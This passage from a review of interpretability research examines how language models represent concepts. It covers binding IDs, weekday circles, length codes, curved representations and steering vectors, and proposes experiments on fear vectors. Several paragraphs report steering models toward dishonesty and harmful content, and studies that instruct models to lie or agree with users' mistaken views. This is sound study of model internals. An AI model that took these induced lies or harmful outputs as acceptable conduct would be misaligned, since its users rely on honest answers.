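Building the vector by hand would not show whether a fear of snakes has its own direction either. Suppose a researcher adds a general fear vector to a snake vector and the model writes about a terror of snakes. With only one attitude and one object active, later blocks could have combined them by default, even if the model normally uses a binding code. If the model did not write about a fear of snakes, the reason might be that the researcher used the ordinary snake vector instead of the one that represents snakes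 as a feared object.

Reading the concepts with classifiers has the same limitation. Zhang and McCoy proved that linear classifiers can read a product code if the vectors for the positions are linearly independent. A product code also produces constant offsets. In the example above, changing the feared animal from dogs to snakes adds (1, −2, 0, 0) whichever animal the person loves. A plain sum would produce a constant offset too, so finding one doesn't distinguish the two codes.

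Zhang and McCoy also fitted product codes to real activations, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object in place of fear and love. In three language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, the code accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the activations at the full stop. They used it to calculate how an activation should change when one occupation replaces another. Inserting the calculated change affected the models' answers almost exactly as much as transplanting the real activation did (*r* > 0.999 across layers and token positions).

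This is good evidence that each combination of a word and a position contributes a fixed vector that the model uses, but weaker evidence that these vectors follow a shared rule. In the transplant experiment, the code had 128 numbers for each of 82 words and 4 for each of three positions. That is enough to give every combination its own arbitrary vector, so separate directions would fit equally well. Predicting combinations absent from the fitting data is a stricter test. Zhang and McCoy report that their code generalised to such combinations, in an experiment they describe as exploratory.

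### How language models keep pairs together

Models can also avoid the ambiguity by spreading a pair over several tokens. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30b short texts about where two people live, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds a tag, called a binding ID, to the activations of each pair, so that Alice and France share one tag and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would then retrieve the place with Bob's tag.

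To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags from 500 samples and used it to swap the tags on the countries, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. The model then placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the tags on the people as well restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

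The tags also worked across tasks. In a version with three people, where guessing would be right 33% of the time, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's own tags with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with tags from sentences about people's favorite foods and 71% with tags from sentences about colored shapes, compared with 88% with tags from the original task.

Each activation in this scheme is the sum of a content vector and a tag. A model could represent "fears snakes and loves dogs" by giving "fears" and "snakes" one tag and "loves" and "dogs" another, without having a vector for fear of snakes. A steering vector could not link fear to snakes this way, because steering adds the same vector at every token, so any tag in it would mark all the tokens alike.

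Tags alone also cannot explain how a researcher extracts a working fear vector from one formatting marker, because a tag records only that two tokens belong together, not what they are. The marker's activation has to contain the object itself. Feng and Steinhardt found something closer to this in a multiple-choice task where another model, tulu-13b, had to match letters to the options "Positive" and "Negative". They took a prompt with the letters swapped and copied over only the activations at the end of each option. This almost completely switched the model's answers, even though the text at those tokens was identical in both prompts, so those few activations must have contained the letter as well as the option.

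Later work complicates the account based on tags. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that retrieving an item by its position in a list works well near the beginning and end but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models compensated with two other mechanisms that gave sharper signals. Retrieval by position should therefore work for a character with two attitudes but might be unreliable for one with a long list of fears.

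In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether one token can hold information about two people. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained classifiers on the activations at the ends of sentences. While the model was reading about one character, the classifiers could also identify the previous character's trait. The classifier weights for the current and previous characters' traits were nearly uncorrelated (*r* = 0.11), so the model used different directions for the same trait depending on whether it belonged to the current or previous character.

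This looks like the slots that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, but imperfectly. If one rotation turned every current-character vector into its previous-character counterpart, the similarities between traits would be the same in both slots, but the two sets of similarities correlated at only 0.34. The mapping between slots may be more complicated than a rotation, or part of each vector may be specific to the combination of trait and slot.

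The model also made limited use of the previous character's slot. The slot helped it answer who came after Alice and whether two neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. A classifier could also read the trait from the slot, but when Bogdan and Lindsey altered the slot and asked for the name of the tall character, the model's answer did not change.

They then wrote sentences that attached two pairs to one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", each followed by a sentence that swapped the roles and replaced "food" with "drinks". Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at recalling who did what, and Llama-3.3-70B often answered wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the combined sentences most consistently. When each fact had its own sentence, most models were almost perfect. The open models seem to depend on a separate token for each pair, which matters for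 steering with two attitudes at once.

### Steering towards two concepts

Beaglehole and colleagues combined their vectors for poetry and dishonesty with weights of 1.2 and 1.0 and a shared strength of 0.4, giving coefficients of 0.48 and 0.40 at every block. Their examples include false statements in verse. For Shakespearean English and harmful content, the coefficients were 0.50 and 0.25.

Beaglehole and colleagues succeeded in steering with weighted sums of vectors, which according to them two earlier studies had failed to do. Stolfo and colleagues had worked with instructions about format, length and particular words, and van der Weij and colleagues with questions that have two possible answers. Beaglehole and colleagues attribute their success to their method, but they also used different concepts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method or the concepts explain the result.

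None of these combinations requires binding. Verse and dishonesty both apply to the whole answer, so the model cannot attach them to the wrong things. The results show that two vectors can work together in the same activations, which is also necessary for steering with two attitudes. They do not show whether the model could keep track of which attitude goes with which animal.

### Experiments that could decide

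A researcher could begin by comparing fear and love of the same objects. This takes four vectors, for fear of snakes, love of snakes, fear of dogs and love of dogs, each calculated by the difference in means and not yet scaled to length 1. The useful quantity is

*D* = *v*(fear, snakes) − *v*(love, snakes) − *v*(fear, dogs) + *v*(love, dogs).

If the vectors are plain sums, all the terms cancel, including the role-play that all four prefixes share, so *D* is zero. With the product code from the example, *D* is (2, 1, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 2, 1) − (1, 3, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 3) = (1, −2, −1, 2). This equals the difference between the two people in the earlier table, so *D* measures how well the code distinguishes them.

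In practice *D* will never be exactly zero. The researcher could estimate how much of it is noise by calculating *D* separately for two random halves of the statements, because a real effect should point the same way in both. A plain sum could also give a consistent *D* if one prefix worked more strongly than another, for example because loving snakes is unusual. In that case *D* would be a combination of the vectors for fear, love, snakes, dogs and role-play, whereas a binding code would normally add a component that those vectors can't produce in any combination.

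A consistent *D* of that kind would reject the plain sum, but either separate directions or a binding code could produce it. Testing more objects would help to distinguish the two. With a binding code, the difference between fearing and loving an object depends on the object in a regular way, so it should be similar for snakes and lizards and less similar for snakes and buttons. We would have no reason to expect this pattern with separate directions.

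A stronger test is to predict a fear that was left out of the fitting. If fear of snakes is a plain sum, its vector should equal the vector for love of snakes plus the average of fear minus love for other objects. To test for a binding code, researchers can use the other fears to fit a matrix that turns object vectors into fear vectors, then apply it to the vector for snakes. If each fear has its own direction, neither prediction should be closer to the actual vector than the average of the other fear vectors is.

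That average is an important baseline, because the shared role-play and general fear could make it closely resemble the vector for snakes. The researcher should subtract it before comparing predictions, and steer with each predicted vector to see whether the model names the right animal. The roughly 100 fears on the benchmark are too few to determine a matrix with 16.8 million entries. The researcher would have to restrict the matrix to a few dimensions or extract more fears, which is easy because each new fear needs only a new prefix.

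*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for binding IDs. It estimates the IDs from half the entities and tests them on the other half, so a successful swap can't depend on particular words.

The most direct test is to steer the model with two attitudes at once. The researcher adds the vectors for fear of snakes and love of dogs, then asks what the model would do if it met a snake and, separately, a dog. The researcher then repeats the questions with the vectors for fear of dogs and love of snakes. If each vector is just an attitude vector plus an animal vector, the two combinations are identical, and the answers should not differ systematically. If the answers change with the pairing, the vectors must contain information about which attitude goes with which animal.

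A failure would be harder to interpret. The vectors might distinguish the pairs even if the model cannot use two of them at the same token, as Bogdan and Lindsey's results suggest for open models. Adding two vectors at full strength might also damage the answers, so the researcher would need to try lower strengths. To check the questions, the researcher could put both attitudes in an ordinary prompt and ask about each animal without steering. If the model answered correctly from the prompt but not when steered, it probably relies on separate tokens to distinguish the attitudes, which a vector added at every token cannot imitate.

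## Concepts that one direction does not capture

A fear of snakes could be a sum, a separate direction or the product of a binding code, but in all three cases each block would represent it with one fixed vector. Researchers have found other concepts that models represent by a position on a circle, the length of a vector or a position along a curve, and some whose direction changes with the prompt.

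These findings count against the claim that all features are directions, but not against the claim that some are. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) call these claims the strong and weak forms of the linear representation hypothesis in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They credit the distinction to Lewis Smith's 2024 post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

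### Seven days on a circle

Sunday comes right after Saturday and right before Monday. A circle can represent this order, but a straight line can't because it separates the first and last days of the week. In the table, the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, so neighbouring days are 360°/7 ≈ 51.4° apart.

| Day | Angle | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
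| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same *x* coordinate. The *y* coordinate is different for every day, but from lowest to highest the days run Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday. No single direction can put the days in order from Monday to Sunday, because the projection would have to rise on six of the seven steps between days. Going round the circle, the projection onto any direction rises for half of the way and falls for the other half, so it rises on at most four steps. With both coordinates, a model can recover the angle, which gives the order.

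There is also no fixed vector for "tomorrow", so moving forward a day requires a rotation. Moving from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78), but adding the same vector to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is at 136° and still closer to Thursday than to any other day.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular representations in language models. They grouped the features of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, then looked for groups that could not be split into simpler parts. A group can be split if its parts vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or never occur together, like breeds of dog. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each formed a circle in calendar order.

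To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In the early blocks, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so a model can have a circular representation without being able to calculate with it.

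### What lies between the days

Engels and colleagues also noticed that in Mistral 7B the activation for "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday, and the one for "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday. This suggested that the model could represent any moment of the week on a continuous ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that idea on three models and concluded that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B.

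They moved activations around the ring in equal steps at block 2 and measured the effect on the model's output. The output barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. The stable regions extended outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. When they steered at block 28, close to the output, the changes were smoother. They think Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth transitions between days earlier in 2026 because they steered at a late block.

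Time of day had little effect on the activation's position around the ring. Naming a clock time moved it by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Gupta and colleagues then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally large change along a direction outside the plane of the ring shifted the predicted time by one to two hours.

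Activations for sentences that left the choice between two days uncertain didn't fall in the gaps between the spokes either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed on one of the two days' spokes and moved towards the centre as the day became less certain. It was 21% to 27% closer to the centre when the sentence gave both days equal weight than when it gave one day as certain.

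In ordinary web text, activations for the same day of the week were widely scattered. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the ring. A common shift would be expected if the model adds a vector for the context to a vector for the day.

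The case for separate states isn't conclusive, because the names of the days are separate words and the model's predictions of those words account for a substantial part of the pattern of stability. Gupta and colleagues also say that researchers don't yet know whether stability reliably identifies the activations that a model normally produces. Still, their results make the best-known counterexample less radical than it first seemed, because each day has its own direction even though putting the days in order takes two dimensions.

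The circle's role in calculation is also less certain than it was in 2024. Gupta and colleagues cite later work by Feucht and colleagues as evidence that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute.

### Codes that depend on length

Csordás and colleagues studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and have to store all of it in a single list of numbers. They trained GRUs of several sizes to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols. The smallest networks gave a token the same direction wherever it appeared in the sequence, and encoded the token's position by the length of its vector.

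A linear classifier can't read this code. For example, suppose *a* is (1, 0), *b* is (0, 1), and the network stores the first token at full length and the second at a tenth of that length.

| Sequence | Stored activation |
|---|---|
| *bb* | (0, 1.1) |
| *ba* | (0.1, 1) |
| *ab* | (1, 0.1) |
| *aa* | (1.1, 0) |

All four activations lie on one line, and the second token alternates *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* along it, so no single split of the line can identify that token. The network can still identify it by reading the longest vector first, outputting the corresponding token, subtracting the vector, and then reading what remains.

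To test this explanation, Csordás and colleagues edited the stored activation to replace one token with another, then checked whether the network repeated the edited sequence. They tried three kinds of edit, assuming in the first that each position has its own set of linear dimensions, in the second that each pair of neighbouring tokens does, and in the third that a vector's length encodes position. The table shows how often each kind of edit worked.

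| Numbers in the activation | Dimensions for each position | Dimensions for each pair | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks used only the length code, while the larger ones had linear representations. A plausible reason is that linear representations need more space. Giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction at each of nine positions takes 270 directions, which is a lot to fit into 64 numbers. The length-based edits also worked on the large networks, but Csordás and colleagues suspect they worked because they can imitate how those networks store tokens.

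They did not test transformers, but they note that language models also have to fit many concepts into relatively few dimensions. In the weekday representations of Llama-3.1-8B, length reflects how definitely a sentence specifies a day, but direction still determines which day it is.

Steering can still change the second token. Adding (0.1, −0.1) changes it from *b* to *a*, whatever the first token is. Adding ten times that vector changes the first token instead. So with a length code, the steering strength determines which concept changes.

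### Curves for graded quantities

Some quantities vary by degree, and a model may represent them along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers, such as 533, 460, 689, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a chosen mean and spread. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. As the mean increased from 300 to 700 with the spread held constant, the model's activations followed a curve.

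Nine linear classifiers, one for each mean, still identified the right mean 87% of the time at the first block and 99% at the last. But a classifier trained to tell 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means, and its accuracy fell for pairs farther along the curve. The direction that indicates a larger mean therefore depends on the current mean.

Sarfati and colleagues steered activations for 300 in a straight line toward those for 700, adding half the difference between the two means. The predictions moved to around 500, as intended, but spread out far more than they should have. When the researchers followed the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to its target.

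For example, on a quarter circle, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie at distance 1 from the centre, but the point halfway along the straight line between them, (0.5, 0.5), lies at only about 0.71. If the model used distance from the centre to represent something else, steering in a straight line would change that too.

Sarfati and colleagues also report that adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread did not reconstruct the activations for different combinations of the two. This challenges additivity more directly than the circle of days does. They caution that their results cover only numerical tasks, and that natural language rarely offers quantities a researcher can vary so precisely.

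### Directions that turn with depth and context

A concept may be linear in every prompt but have different directions in different prompts. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to be honest or to lie about factual statements. They computed the difference in mean activations between true and false statements at each block, separately for each instruction. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early blocks, began to diverge around block 9, and ended up nearly opposite.

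The factuality direction also rotated when Yang and colleagues told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinions, and the left-right direction rotated when the model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint. Copying activations from a few attention heads in the lying runs into the honest runs changed both the answers and the factuality direction. Yang and colleagues infer that the two changes have a common cause, but say the experiment doesn't show that the rotation causes the lie.

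A simpler explanation for the reversal may be that the late direction represents the answer the model is about to give. A model instructed to lie answers "false" to true statements, so the direction would reverse even if the model's representation of the facts had not changed.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tried to rule out a similar problem. They fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B from yes-or-no questions with no preceding conversation, but it reversed when the prompt declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data to find a direction that separated factual from false answers, whichever the prompt asked for.

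This direction still reversed during some conversations, but only for questions related to the conversation's topic. After a conversation about the model's consciousness, it reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" but mostly held for basic science questions. Replaying a conversation written by another model had a similar effect, while a science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker one. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations change with the role the conversation leads it to play. They also found that steering along a direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

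A vector fitted on one kind of prompt may work poorly on another. Its effect depends on its cosine similarity with the direction that works in the new context. At a similarity of 0.5, steering at strength 0.6 moves the activation only 0.3 along that direction. At −0.9, the same steering moves it 0.54 in the opposite direction.

Vectors that point in different directions can still be equally useful. Braun compared seven prompt formats whose vectors pointed in distinct directions, and found that they worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same datasets. The vectors may share the component that matters and differ only in irrelevant ones. For example, (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71) have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 but push an activation equally far along the first axis.

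### Linear in more than one dimension

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis reply that a linear representation can have more than one dimension. Chris Olah set out this view in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), partly in response to Engels and colleagues. He wrote that his team's earlier definition had mixed up the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second claim more important.

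In Olah's version, a representation is linear if different features combine by addition and scaling up a feature's vector makes the feature more intense. A feature can therefore occupy several dimensions, with each of its values on its own ray from the origin and intensity increasing outwards along the ray.

Engels and colleagues accept this distinction. They had titled an earlier version of their paper "Not all language model features are linear", and they now describe their circles as linear in the sense that each lies within a low-dimensional linear space. Their multi-dimensional version of the hypothesis writes an activation as

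*h* = *V*₁*f*₁ + *V*₂*f*₂ + … ,

where each *f*ᵢ is a short list of numbers, such as the *x* and *y* coordinates of a day, and the matrix *V*ᵢ places that list in activation space, nearly perpendicular to the other features. If every list contains only one number, this becomes the ordinary weighted sum of concept vectors.

Weekdays fit this version well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre reflects the certainty. Olah had suggested testing whether such a feature is truly continuous by checking whether a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. The clock-time results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model makes little use of these in-between positions.

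Other counterexamples remain. The code in small GRUs breaks the rule about scaling, because lengthening a token's vector changes the sequence position it encodes. The curves for mean and spread break the rule about addition. Directions that change during conversations raise a different problem, because both versions of the hypothesis assume that a feature's vectors stay the same across contexts. A commenter on Smith's post warns that a vaguer definition of "feature" could protect the hypothesis from counterexamples. Olah's definition is wider than the original, but these cases show that evidence can still count against the hypothesis.

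Defenders can also argue that one direction may be enough to steer a concept even when the full representation is richer. In the worked example, no single direction puts the days in order, but the *x* axis is enough to detect Monday and steer towards it. Monday has a projection of 1 onto this axis and no other day exceeds 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday. Adding (3, 0) to any of the seven days brings it within 20° of Monday, closer than to any other day.

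### What carries over to fears

A fear of snakes is one member of a set of fears, just as Monday is one of the days of the week. The vector for this fear has to bring up snakes, but it doesn't have to put fears in any order. Even if a model arranged its fears on a circle or a more complicated surface, each fear could still have a direction that produces it. Circular representations, such as that of the days of the week, are therefore weak evidence against a direction for any particular fear.

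Curves could matter more, because fear varies in intensity. If the activations for mild unease about snakes and for terror of them lie on a curve, steering in a straight line might change something besides the intensity, just as it changed the spread of the predicted numbers. The benchmark's yes-or-no judgements would not detect this if the answer still mentioned snakes. For broad personality traits, Blas and colleagues found that the effect of steering usually grew almost in proportion to the steering strength, which gives no sign of a serious problem. But they measured behavior along one line and did not check whether ordinary activations for different intensities lie on it.

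If the length of a fear vector encoded the object of the fear, the same vector would bring up one object at a low steering strength and a different one at a high strength. A researcher could look for this in the benchmark's existing answers, since the model answered every question at several strengths. This would not be visible in the published scores, because they count only the best answer to each question.

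The finding that directions change with context seems the most relevant of these, since a fear vector comes from a role-play prompt and Lampinen and colleagues link the changes they saw to role-play. Davarmanesh and colleagues fit a separate vector at each block, so their method allows the direction to change with depth. But all their training prompts have the same short format, and the test questions are short too. A vector that scores well on those questions might fail, or have the opposite effect, late in a conversation about a character who has learned to like snakes.

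None of these studies directly tested whether a narrow attitude, such as a fear of one object, has a nonlinear representation. Braun's work on AI assistant behaviors comes closest, but Braun infers nonlinearity from unreliable steering, which can also result from reading the wrong token.

Successful steering doesn't settle whether one direction captures a concept either. A direct test could use prefixes of increasing intensity, such as "slightly uneasy about snakes", "afraid of snakes" and "terrified of snakes". If intensity works by scaling, the difference from the unprefixed activations should grow longer without changing direction. If the direction turns steadily as the fear grows, and turns the same way in two random halves of the statements, the representation is curved. Moods should get the same test, with prefixes from "slightly irritated" to "furious", because curvature in both moods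 and fears could not explain why fears were harder to extract.
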